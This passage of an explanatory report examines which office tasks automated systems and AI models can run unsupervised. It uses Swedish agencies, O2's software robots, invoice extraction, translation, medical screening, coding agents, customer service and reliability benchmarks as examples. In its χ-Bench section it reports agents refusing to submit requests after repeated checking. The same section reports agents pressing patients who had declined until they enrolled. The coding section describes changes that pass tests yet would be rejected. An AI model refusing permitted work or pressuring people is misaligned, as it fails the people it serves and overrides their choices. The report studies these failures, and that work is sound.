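| Learner drivers' permits | 353,000 | 56% | None since 2018 |

All three work in much the same way. The software runs a fixed set of checks and issues a decision if the case passes them all. Otherwise the case goes to an officer, who either decides it or corrects the problem and returns it to the software.

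The tax agency's high rate is partly due to its online form, which won't accept a return with missing entries or sums that don't add up. The agency estimates that paper returns contain five times as many of these errors. In 2019 it still needed the equivalent of 340 full-time staff to correct them and to read the notes that taxpayers add to their returns.

Parental benefit has a lower automation rate partly because the software can only approve claims, while an officer makes every refusal, including partial ones. Leaving refusals to officers seems sensible, because a wrongful refusal can leave a family short of money and automated benefit decisions have done serious harm in other countries. Despite this limit, the share decided automatically doubled from 28% in 2014, the first year of automation.

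Staff at all three agencies told the auditors that nobody had found a programming error in these processes, but this is limited evidence because the agencies hardly looked for errors. The strongest evidence comes from the transport agency, which used to check samples of fully automatic permits and says it never found a mistake. It no longer checks samples and investigates only when somebody suspects an error.

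The agencies did find many errors in the information people gave them. In 2016 the social insurance agency examined 1,000 randomly chosen parental-benefit cases, including some that officers had decided, and found errors in 10% of the cases, affecting 2% of the days paid for. Applicants had made all of the errors, some deliberately and some by accident, and the agency worried most about parents who claimed for days when they were working. As with the catheters, the software can apply the rule correctly to a false statement.

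### Software robots at Telefónica O2

Many clerical tasks are too small to justify a system like Medicare's. They often consist of copying information between programs that don't connect, and in the 2010s companies began using robotic process automation for this work. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes an early adopter, a British mobile phone company.

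In 2010 O2 tried the software on two simple, frequent tasks: moving a customer's number to a new SIM card, and crediting an account with an amount someone had already calculated. The scripts logged in with their own username and worked so fast that O2's security team took them for an intruder.

By April 2015, O2 had automated 15 core processes, about 35% of its back-office transactions. More than 160 "robots", each a software licence, processed between 400,000 and 500,000 transactions a month. Three people developed the scripts. O2 put its three-year return at 650% to 800%, and customers made over 80% fewer calls to chase up requests. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), a later journal article, gives annual returns of up to 200%.

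These results need some caution because Blue Prism, which sold O2 the software, sponsored the research, and much of the account comes from O2's manager. The account also gives no measured error rate for the scripts. The same researchers wrote about other adopters that year, for instance in *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (2015), but companies whose projects failed probably had less reason to take part in the research.

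Lacity and colleagues recommend this kind of automation for tasks that are frequent, standardised, rule-based and mature, meaning well documented and stable. O2's manager, Wayne Butterfield, added that a task needs an identifiable beginning and end. The number of steps mattered little. In practice, O2 automated a task only if doing so would save at least three full-time staff. As a rough guide, this meant a task of a few minutes that came up 1,000 times a week, or a half-hour task that came up 30 times a day. (Thirty half-hours are closer to two people's work than three, so O2 can't have applied the guide very strictly.)

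Before automating anything, O2 looked for tasks it could drop. Staff had been checking hundreds of thousands of orders to find perhaps one that had not gone out. The check wasn't worth doing, even though a script could have done it quickly and accurately and O2 could have counted that as a success. Dropping and simplifying tasks cut the number of staff by 10%.

Some of the remaining tasks turned out to have incomplete rules. When O2 opened advance orders for the iPhone, a few excited customers ordered it several times. A clerk would probably have guessed that each wanted one phone, but the scripts sent every order. O2 had to add what Butterfield called "common sense" rules to processes whose rules had seemed complete because clerks had been filling the gaps without anyone noticing.

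The scripts also needed better computers than O2 had planned for. At first they ran two to three times slower than people, and O2 took about 16 weeks to fix this. The machine that coordinated them worked with 20 robots but failed with four times as many.

### Why scripts break

The first screen-based tools recorded a user's clicks and replayed them. These recordings store the position of each click, so if a software update moves the "Save" button and puts "Delete" in its place, the script clicks "Delete". Newer scripts usually look for a button's label or its name in the page's code, so they can find a button that has moved but may miss one that has been renamed.

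A script can make errors even when a website's layout stays the same, as the Brazilian clinic's script did when it downloaded five unwanted documents. Schulz and colleagues traced these errors to the way the site shows reports in frames, which are small pages inside the main page. The script chose the largest frame, which wasn't always the report, or tried to read a frame that was still loading. A fixed program gives the same output only if it receives the same input, and a loading delay changes the input. The script's accuracy therefore differed by 0.44 percentage points between two rounds with the same patients, while the language-model agent's differed by 3.51 points.

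These failures can do damage before anyone notices them, because such workflows typically start on a schedule or after an event and then run unattended, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* describes. For example, a clerk may arrive in the morning to find that the night's work was not done.

A change in the rules is harder to notice than a change on the screen, because a program with an out-of-date rule keeps running and produces normal-looking results, while a script that can't find a button usually stops with an error message. Somebody therefore has to keep the rules current for as long as the system runs. Medicare, for example, updates its checks on combinations of codes every quarter. This work is easy to underfund. According to GAO, incentives for Medicare's contractors to use effective automatic checks made up 3% or less of their award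 fees in fiscal year 2011.

An organisation may also lose the ability to do the work by hand. When the Swedish transport agency's systems slowed in 2019, long queues of permit applications built up. Its staff told Riksrevisionen that the licensing department no longer had enough officers to process all the cases manually.

### When a fixed program beats a language model

For a task with clear rules and structured data, a fixed program is still a better choice than a language model in 2026. However, a language model can make many of the same decisions without anyone writing out the rules, and it handles changes on the screen better.

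In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of handling 400 requests, each of which required choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 handled every request. In the other, the same model wrote a program once, and the program then handled the requests without the model. Suppliers charge for the use of models by the token, a short piece of text.

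| | Program written once | Model used every time |
|---|---|---|
| Same output when repeated | 100% | 95% |
| Typical time per transaction | 4.5 milliseconds | 2,004 milliseconds |
| Tokens to write the program | 9,600 | 0 |
| Tokens per transaction | 0 | 552 |
| Estimated monthly cost for a million transactions | $555 | $22,000 |

The program breaks even on tokens after about 17 transactions (9,600 / 552 ≈ 17.4). The estimated monthly saving is probably too high, because it assumes three times the price that Anthropic charged for this model at launch. At the launch price, using the model every time would cost about 15 times as much as the program, not 40. The estimate also leaves out the time people spend specifying and testing the program. Most of the researchers work for XY.AI Labs, a company that develops this approach. Even if the model were cheaper or more accurate, a firm that used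 it every time would still pay for the same reasoning with each transaction. Agents that navigate business software on their own cost far more. In the most expensive case that Bechard and colleagues report, a browser agent cost $6.49 per task.

Programs are also easier to audit. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) points out that a program's code is itself the explanation, and an analyst can read, test and correct it. But code written by a model may take longer to read. Trooskens and colleagues' programs averaged 23.8 on a standard measure of the number of separate paths through code, compared with 8 for code written by people.

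The advantage disappears when the input is irregular. On 5,680 invoices with poor scans and hundreds of different layouts, fixed text patterns correctly extracted 20.3% of the key fields, such as the invoice number and total. The language model extracted 80.0%, as did a combined system in which fixed code controlled the process and called the model only to read each field. That accuracy is far too low for paying invoices unchecked, but three-way matching would stop many of the misread totals because they wouldn't agree with the order.

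Combining a model with fixed code is often the best choice. *Compiled AI* gives the example of an insurer deciding whether to pay for a drug used for diabetes and weight loss. The model reads the doctor's notes and extracts four facts: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood-sugar measurement, the body mass index, and whether other treatments have failed. Fixed code then sends the case to a person if the blood-sugar figure is implausible. Otherwise, it approves patients who have diabetes, approves those with a body mass index of at least 30 for whom other treatments have failed, and refuses everyone else.

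The plausibility check catches only absurd numbers. If the model wrongly records a diabetes diagnosis, the code approves the drug, and if the model misses one, the code may refuse a patient who qualifies. Leaving refusals to an officer, as Sweden does, would catch the second mistake if the officer read the notes.

### Language models that write and repair programs

Writing such programs used to account for much of the cost of automation, but language models have made it very cheap. Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, had six models write workflows for 29 real IT tasks on a commercial platform. Over 2,784 runs, a workflow cost between 0.8 and 20 cents. At that price, the cost of writing a workflow no longer rules out automating tasks that fall well short of O2's threshold of three full-time staff, though someone still has to test and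 maintain the workflow.

Programs need testing because they can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. Wrenn and colleagues at IBM distinguish a workflow with a valid structure, which software can check automatically, from one that does what the user meant. In the trial by Trooskens and colleagues, all 400 generated programs ran without errors, but 16 gave wrong answers. The researchers caught them before use only because they had a set of correct answers for comparison. A firm automating a task that its clerks already do can build such a set from old cases.

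Models can also repair scripts. Schulz and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model found the relevant parts of a web page and wrote a script that could extract them without the model. If a change to the page breaks the script, the firm can have the model write a new one. This offers much of an agent's flexibility, and the firm pays for the model only when something breaks. The earlier work covered three websites, too few to give a good estimate of how often such repairs succeed.

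A repaired script needs the same tests as a new one, since it may now run without an error but copy the wrong column. Old cases should give the same results as before if only the screen was redesigned, but a change in the rules should alter some results, and a person has to decide which. If a firm raises its daily meal limit from $60 to $70, claims over $60 and up to $70 should now be approved, and all other results should stay the same. Running both versions of the script on last year's claims would show whether exactly those results changed.

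## Reading, sorting and answering tasks automated by AI models

Invoice matching, Medicare claims and Swedish tax returns suit fixed rules because most of the information arrives in labelled fields. Other office tasks begin with a scan, a recording or a paragraph of prose, which people had to read or listen to until AI models learned to do so from examples. Models now do this well enough to take over much of the work, but they still make mistakes. Whether a task can run without a person depends largely on how many of those mistakes other checks catch.

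### Extracting fields from documents

An extraction system takes a document and a list of the facts a firm wants, such as the invoice number, date and total, and returns each fact in a labelled field. Firms used to need a template for every supplier's layout, or a model trained on labelled examples. According to *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026), general-purpose models now extract fields from electricity bills more accurately than older machine-learning methods, without training on such bills, and handle new layouts better. The quality of the written instructions affected accuracy more than the choice of model did.

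*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, from customs forms to bankruptcy filings. The best system scored 95.6% on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing values. The researchers work for the company that sells that system, but a general coding agent running GPT-5.5 came close, at 93.6%.

| | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | Over 50 pages |
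|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus (best overall) | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Coding agent with GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, in a single request | 87.9% | 69.8% | 27.9% |

On long documents, the weaker systems mostly left records out instead of misreading them. They started copying a table correctly, then stopped partway through. On tables of more than a thousand rows, all six models that answered in a single request scored below 10%. Handwriting was less of an obstacle, and the best system scored 93.8% on it.

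A system that scores 95.6% per value would get all ten fields of an invoice right only 0.956¹⁰ ≈ 64% of the time if errors were independent. The real share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster on bad scans, but a buyer should still ask for the share of documents with every field right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on 3,748 artificial bank cheques, reports this share alongside the accuracy of each field.

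A person checking the output needs to find each value in the original document. The best system in the trial by Zhang and colleagues scored 84.9% for correct values with the right page, but only 46.4% for correct values with their exact position. The general-purpose models and coding agents gave no locations by default, so the person checking would have to search the document for every value.

### The model reads and a program decides

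A common design limits the model to reading, as in the drug-approval example from *Compiled AI*. Suppose a clerk scans a supplier's paper invoice for 40 chairs at $85 and 12 desks at $210. The model extracts the supplier number, the order number, the two line items, the subtotal of $5,920, the 5% tax of $296 and the total of $6,216. A fixed program then makes the payment decision. It checks whether these values are consistent and, if they are, applies the firm's matching rules and pays or holds the invoice.

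The tests work because an invoice contains the same information more than once, and because the firm already holds some of it.

| Misreading | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total read as $6,276 | Subtotal plus tax equals total | Caught: $5,920 + $296 = $6,216 |
| 40 chairs read as 46 | Quantity times price equals the line amount | Caught: 46 × $85 = $3,910, not $3,400 |
| Line for the desks left out | Lines add up to the subtotal | Caught: $3,400, not $5,920 |
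| Supplier 40817 read as 40877 | Supplier exists and placed order belongs to it | Caught, unless both numbers fit |
| 03/04 read as March 4, not April 3 | Date exists and is not in the future | Missed if both dates have passed |

The check for missing lines is especially valuable because the main failure on long documents is leaving out records. The date error needs a different fix, such as recording each supplier's date format.

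These checks work only if the model copies what is on the page. If a supplier adds up wrongly and prints a total of $6,276, a model that "corrects" it to $6,216 will produce an invoice that passes, and nobody will learn about the discrepancy. The instructions should therefore tell the model to copy the printed total even if it looks wrong, and the program should do the arithmetic. The checks also can't show that an invoice is genuine. A forged invoice with a changed bank account can still add up, so it is safer for the program to pay the account already on file.

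Suppose the model misreads something important on 40 of 1,000 invoices, and the checks catch 36 of these. The checks also stop 30 invoices that the model read correctly, for instance because a supplier rounds tax differently. A clerk then handles the 66 stopped invoices, and the program processes the other 934. Four of those contain misreadings, compared with 40 if there were no checks.

Separating the two steps also makes errors easier to trace. When the system mishandles an invoice, the stored fields show whether the model misread it or the program applied a bad rule.

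### Transcribing speech

A transcription system turns a recording into text. Researchers usually measure its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. These systems make few errors on clear recordings of people reading aloud. The gains reported in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) imply an error rate of about 1.2% on a standard set of audiobook recordings.

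Meetings are much harder to transcribe. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), the best of seven systems had an error rate of 30.4% on clean recordings and 35.8% on noisy ones. For the other six systems, missing words made up more than 70% of the errors on clean recordings. Some of these may be "ums" and repetitions that no reader would want, but a missing "not" is hard to notice because the sentence still reads well.

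A low word error rate also doesn't guarantee that a transcript has the important details right. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values, such as identifiers, file paths and commands. The best system got 91.8% of the values right. No system got every value right in more than 68.7% of the recordings, which is roughly what one would expect with about five values per recording (0.918⁵ ≈ 65%). The systems with the lowest word error rates were not generally the ones that preserved the most values.

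Software can check some of these values the way it checks an invoice. When a customer gives an order number over the phone, a program can look it up and ask the customer to repeat it if no such order exists. Software can't check the minutes of a meeting this way, so someone who attended has to read them. A transcript that staff use only to search old recordings doesn't need review, because a search will usually still find the conversation if a few words are missing.

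### Translating

Only someone who reads both languages can properly check a translation, and firms often want machine translation because they have no such person. Each year, the research conference WMT has professional annotators judge new translations. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations reached the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. The organisers had chosen texts for their difficulty. Transcribed speech was the hardest to translate, probably because the transcripts contained errors that the translation systems passed on.

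The human translations used as the standard in the 2022 to 2024 competitions also contained errors. *REBEAL* (2026) reports at least one error in between 18.6% and 86.7% of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair. Calling a system "better than a human" also leaves out the kinds of errors each makes. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading systems made fewer errors of meaning than a human translator, but the human's text read more naturally. An awkward sentence does little harm in an instruction manual, so the machine's mix of errors may suit many firms.

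A firm can't yet rely on software to pick out bad translations. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, had seven models translate 3,277 documents into various languages and used automatic quality scores to choose the best version of each. Human annotators later marked the chosen translations out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 80.9, GPT-5.5's 79.0, and those by TranslateGemma, a smaller specialised model, 54.1. Yet TranslateGemma had ranked first on the automatic score the researchers relied on most. The chosen translations averaged 0.55 major errors per passage, compared with 0.30 for human translators, though they would probably have had fewer if the researchers had used only the two strongest models.

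The automatic scores also missed an obvious error. Kanojia and colleagues found that about 145 of the translations initially selected were in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian in place of Kazakh. A simple language-identification program, combined with a penalty for the wrong language, removed them all. Like adding up an invoice, this checks one property that every correct result must have, but it doesn't measure how good the translation is.

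Human editing still greatly improves machine translations of specialised texts. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators who edited the output of three translation services raised its quality score by an average of 16 points, and language-technology experts raised it by an average of 26. A firm can rely on software to give staff the gist of incoming messages, but someone should check a translated contract before the firm signs it.

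### Sorting documents for a lawsuit

In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the case, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. For each document, the output is "relevant" or "not relevant". Lawyers label a sample, a classifier learns from it, and the software ranks the rest. Newer products instead give a language model a written description of what the lawyers want.

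The best-known comparison dates from 2011, when Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that teams using such software identified 76.7% of the relevant documents on average, while people reading every document identified 59.3%. Of the documents that the software-assisted teams selected, 84.7% were relevant, compared with 31.7% for the manual reviewers. American courts have accepted the method since 2012. Tests of newer models on real lawsuits are harder to find because the documents are usually confidential.

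Lawyers can check the software's selection without reading every document. Suppose the software selects 50,000 of a million documents, and lawyers read these and confirm that 40,000 are relevant. They then read a random 2,000 of the 950,000 rejected documents and find that 20, or 1%, are relevant. This suggests that the software missed about 9,500 relevant documents, so it found roughly 81% of all the relevant documents (40,000 / 49,500). The lawyers read only 52,000 documents to get this estimate, and the two sides can then argue about whether 81% is enough.

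Sampling works here because the law requires only a reasonable search. It is less suitable for confidential advice from a company's lawyers, which the company is entitled to withhold. Handing over a single letter can hurt the company's case, so a lawyer normally reads any document that might contain such advice before releasing it.

### Reading medical images

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the image. Staff photograph the eyes of a patient with diabetes, and the software checks the retinas for damage. It recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in a year. In the trial that supported the authorisation, it detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It couldn't give a result for about 4% of patients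 because the photographs weren't good enough.

Several other eye-screening systems have since received similar authorisation, but full autonomy has spread slowly to other kinds of image. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, mostly for medical imaging, and the great majority assist a clinician who makes the decision. One exception in Europe is a system from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, certified in 2022. It can report a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it is highly confident that the image shows nothing abnormal, and it leaves all other X-rays to people.

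The strongest recent evidence on AI in breast screening comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, whose final results were published in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, with the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The trial supports replacing one of the two radiologists with AI for most women, but it did not test replacing both.

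Model accuracy is not the only reason eye screening is easier to automate fully. Screening answers one narrow question, unclear photographs are treated as exceptions, and a wrong referral leads to an unnecessary appointment, not to treatment. A missed case is more serious, but the patient should return within a year, and many patients with diabetes would otherwise not have their eyes examined at all.

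### Making small software changes

Fixing a bug has a clear input (a description of the bug and the existing code), a clear output (the changed code) and an automatic check, since developers usually keep tests that a program must pass. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real bugs from open-source projects, each with tests hidden from the model. By the end of 2025, the best models fixed about 80% of them. Newer models have scored higher, but the score has become less informative. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, after finding that many of the tests rejected correct fixes and that some of the answers were in the models' training data.

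A change can pass the tests and still be unacceptable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of some of these projects to review changes that had passed. In results published in March 2026, it estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Maintainers may object that a change breaks something the tests don't cover, or that the code is hard to read and will cause trouble later. The models that wrote the changes were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better. Similarly, some agents in *SpecBench* passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

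A firm can let an agent write a code change and run the tests by itself, but a developer should normally read the result before customers use it. Very small and repetitive changes are an exception. For example, if an agent only corrects spelling in a help page, a program can confirm that no other file has changed and publish the correction.

### Answering customers

A customer-service system answers a question or acts on a request, for example by issuing a refund. The customer is often the only person who checks the result. Firms report a resolution rate, the share of conversations that the software finishes, and an escalation rate, the share that it passes to an employee. The two may not add up to 100%, because some customers give up. Suppose that of 1,000 customers, 700 get what they need, 200 reach an employee and 100 give up. The resolution rate is 70%, but a firm that counts every conversation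 that didn't reach an employee as resolved will report 80%.

The AI assistant at Klarna, a Swedish payments company, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the company's customer chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. By November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, cxm.world (2025) reports. These are Klarna's own figures, and they measure how much work the assistant did, not customer satisfaction.

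Klarna nevertheless scaled back its attempt to do without people. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...*, reports that the company began recruiting human representatives again in 2025, and that its chief executive acknowledged it had gone too far in relying on the chatbot to cut costs. People were to provide a premium service, while the assistant continued to handle the easy questions and the amount of work it did kept growing.

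IBM's software handles 94% of employees' questions about matters such as leave and pay, according to Illingworth's *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026). If the rest go to staff, the escalation rate is about 6%, compared with roughly a third in Klarna's first month. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. An employer knows who is asking and wrote the policies that most of the questions concern, whereas a payments company has to handle disputes involving shops it doesn't control.

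Refund requests, like invoices, can be split between a model and a fixed program. The model reads a message such as "the blue one arrived cracked" and identifies the order and the reason. The program checks that the order exists, that the customer hasn't already had a refund and that the amount is below a limit. These checks stop a customer from talking the model into a $5,000 refund, but they don't catch one who lies about damage to a $20 mug.

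Customers also need a working way to reach a person. From January 1, 2027, a California law will require companies with revenue above $500 million to connect a customer to a staff member within 15 minutes or schedule a return call, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The software company Zendesk has stopped charging for conversations that a human finishes. This gives Zendesk an incentive to resolve more conversations without a human, but also to make human staff harder to reach, so buyers should count the customers who give up.

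### When a written policy is not enough

A complete written policy is not always enough for a model to handle harder requests. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 75 tasks in American health insurance. The agents worked in a simulation of 20 healthcare programs, with a handbook of 1,290 documents covering medical criteria, insurance rules and office procedures. The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software completed 28.0% of the tasks.

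One group of tasks concerned prior authorization, in which a doctor's office asks an insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The agent had to confirm the patient's coverage, gather evidence from the medical records, submit the request and respond to the insurer's questions. An agent running GPT-5.5 that handled only the doctor's side succeeded on seven of 23 tasks (30.4%). When a second GPT-5.5 agent handled the insurer's side and both agents had to pass every check, the success rate fell to 0%.

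Some drop was inevitable because the second test required more. On a separate set of insurer tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 32.0% of the time. If the two sides had succeeded independently at these rates, both would have passed on about 10% of the tasks, or two of the 23. The chance of both passing on none of them would then be about one in ten.

The reasons for failure are stronger evidence. In 18 cases, the insurer's medical director never finished deciding, and in two the request was never submitted. Another five failed the final grading, which brings the total to 25, so the counts must overlap or include something else. Five tasks required the doctor to discuss the case directly with the insurer's physician, but the agents requested none of these discussions and held two others that were not required.

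The handbook helped in places. On the insurer's side, removing the operating procedures cut GPT-5.5's success rate from 32.0% to 17.3%. But misreading the policy's wording accounted for only 13.2% of the 5,886 failed attempts across all agents. Errors of medical or procedural judgement accounted for 35.4%, often because an agent had the right rule and evidence but applied the rule to the evidence incorrectly. In another 23.3%, the agent never took a required final step. On the doctor's side, part of the handbook sometimes made results worse, because agents kept checking and then refused to submit the request.

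Giving an agent a policy also doesn't ensure that it will respect the policy's purpose. In another group of tasks, agents offered patients a place in a care programme. In 337 failed attempts, the agent kept rephrasing and widening the offer until a patient who had refused said yes. A firm that counted only enrolments would have recorded these attempts as successes.

These figures and the far better customer-service results measure different things. Most customers ask easy questions, and the software can pass the hard ones to staff. Chen and colleagues selected long cases, stopped each attempt after 30 minutes, and counted a refusal to act as a failure, even where a real office might have welcomed it. The exact numbers also depend on the grader: when a different model graded the best agent's work, its score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. The models are no longer the newest, and the study lacks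 a strong human comparison. Even so, an insurer that wants to automate authorization would do better to start with one step, such as having a model extract the diagnosis and test results for a program to compare with the criteria.

Each case should also have its own new session. When agents received all 25 cases of one type in a single session, they completed no more than 8% in any group. They typically had about 21 cases open at once and left most of them unfinished.

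### Which tasks run alone

Transcription and translation each appear twice in the table because a mistake that barely matters in one use can be serious in another, so a model's accuracy alone doesn't determine which group a task belongs in.

| Task | What catches mistakes | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs alone** | | |
| Transcribing clear speech for search | Usually nothing | About 1.2% of words wrong |
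| Translating messages for the gist | The reader, if something makes no sense | Best systems ahead of human translators for 9 of 15 language pairs |
| **Runs alone with exceptions** | | |
| Extracting invoice fields | Sums, supplier list and order records | Best score 95.6% per value |
| Answering common requests | Fixed limits, and customers who ask for a person | About two-thirds of chats at Klarna; 94% of staff queries at IBM |
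| Rejecting irrelevant documents in a lawsuit | Lawyers who read a sample | 77% of relevant documents found (2011) |
| Screening for diabetic eye damage | Staff who retake poor photographs; specialists who see referred patients | 13% of cases missed (2018) |
| **Needs review of every case** | | |
| Writing up meetings | Someone who attended | About 30% of words wrong |
| Translating contracts | An editor who reads both languages | Editing specialised texts adds 16 to 26 points |
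| Reading mammograms | One or two radiologists | 19.5% of cancers missed, against 26.2% without AI |
| Changing software | Tests, then a developer | About 20% failed the tests at the end of 2025; maintainers would reject about half of those that passed |
| Authorizing medical treatment | Staff at the doctor's office and the insurer | 70% failed with one agent, all with two |

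## Measuring whether a system is reliable enough to run alone

A published score, such as 95.6% of values read correctly, measures performance on someone else's documents, usually from a single attempt at each. Before letting a system run alone, a firm has to test it on the firm's own cases and measure how often it makes mistakes that would do serious harm.

Suppose a shop receives about 1,000 refund requests a month by email and wants software to settle those for $100 or less. A sensible test of the software has eight steps.

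| Step | For the refund emails |
|---|---|
| 1. Sample real cases | Draw 300 at random from last year's emails |
| 2. Fix the right answers | Two clerks decide each case separately, then settle their differences |
| 3. Run each case several times | Five runs per email |
| 4. Vary the wording and format | Reword emails, change date formats, make a lookup fail |
| 5. Grade errors by severity | From a clumsy reply to a payment to the wrong person |
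| 6. Apply a threshold | At most 2% wrong decisions, written down before the test |
| 7. Run beside people | For a month, the software decides but doesn't pay |
| 8. Go live with audits | Each month, clerks recheck 100 settled cases chosen at random |

### Cases and correct answers

The sample should be random because staff who are asked for typical emails tend to pick tidy ones. But 300 random emails may not include any from a customer injured by a product, so the shop should collect and report such rare, serious cases separately. It should also leave out any email used to write the software's instructions.

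Answer keys are often wrong, even in well-known tests. τ-bench tests agents in simulated customer service, where they talk to customers played by a language model, look up records, and change bookings or issue refunds. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, every agent's accuracy improved. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because agents no longer looked overconfident when their correct answers were marked wrong.

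Simple questions have the same problem. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of elementary questions for testing AI models in *Humanity's First Exam*. They discarded 115 of the 251 groups whose first question most people could solve, after an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong answers or similar faults. A shop that doesn't audit its test cases will count some of its clerks' mistakes as software errors.

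### Repeated runs

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k runs. If a system has the same chance p of solving a task on every run, and the runs are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Suppose two systems are tested on the same ten tasks. The first has an 80% chance of solving each task. The second always solves the same eight and never solves the other two.

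| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 99.2% | 80% |
| pass^3 | 51.2% | 80% |

The 51.2% figure is 0.8³, which is correct only if the system's attempts at the same task succeed or fail independently of one another. The second system's figures don't need this assumption because its results never vary.

The first system is better if software can run an inexpensive and accurate check on the results, because a firm can rerun it until it succeeds, while rerunning the second will never solve the two tasks it always fails. Without a check, the second is easier to manage because its failures are predictable.

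Real systems mix the two. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 always solved about a third of the software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The best agent in *CoworkerBench* likewise solved many tasks on some runs but not on others.

Pass^k matters most for a recurring task, such as a weekly sales report. If each refund email arrives only once, both of the systems above will get about 20% of them wrong. Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of email.

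Kelly and colleagues estimate pass^4 by running each question six times and calculating the share of possible groups of four runs that contain only successes. If a model is right in five of the six runs, five of the 15 possible groups contain only successes, so its estimated pass^4 on that question is 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead gives (5/6)⁴, or 48%. This shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average, because a success rate that is too high by chance raises the result more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

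The same multiplication applies to the steps within a task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time will complete 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of its tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would have to get about 99.95% of the steps right. These calculations assume that errors are independent and that any single error ruins the result. An agent will do better if it notices and corrects its mistakes, or if its errors cluster in the same tasks, because that leaves more tasks without errors.

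### Reliability over two years of progress

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and measured their reliability separately from their success. They took four dimensions of reliability from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems, and divided them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the measures cover | Example of a failure |
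|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used | The agent grants a refund on three runs and refuses it on two |
| Robustness | Faulty tools, changed formats, reworded instructions | The agent understands "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence is accurate, whether it separates right from wrong, and a score combining both | The agent is equally sure of its right and wrong answers |
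| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | The agent charges the wrong amount |

The researchers used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance involving web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times. They also reworded every task in five ways, renamed and reordered data, and gave the agents' tools a 20% chance of failing.

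Overall reliability rose only a little over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and very small gains on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured setting may make consistent behaviour easier, though they can't rule out other explanations, such as a difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks.

The definition of consistency accounts for some of the slow progress. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of successful runs, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. A model that used to fail a task every time and now solves it four times out of five therefore scores as less consistent, although its users are much better off. The researchers deliberately chose this definition to keep reliability separate from success, but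 it means that a model can fail far less often without its reliability score rising.

The individual measures changed in different ways. Agents handled faulty tools and changed formats well, but many still had trouble when someone just reworded the request. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. The newest models broke rules much less often.

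Two benchmarks cover only a small part of office work, and 26 tasks is a small number to base a trend on. Rabanser and colleagues also note that they tried only one agent setup on each benchmark, that a language model judged the safety violations, and that other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. They set the models to minimise random variation where possible, so agents with ordinary settings may be less reliable than the results suggest.

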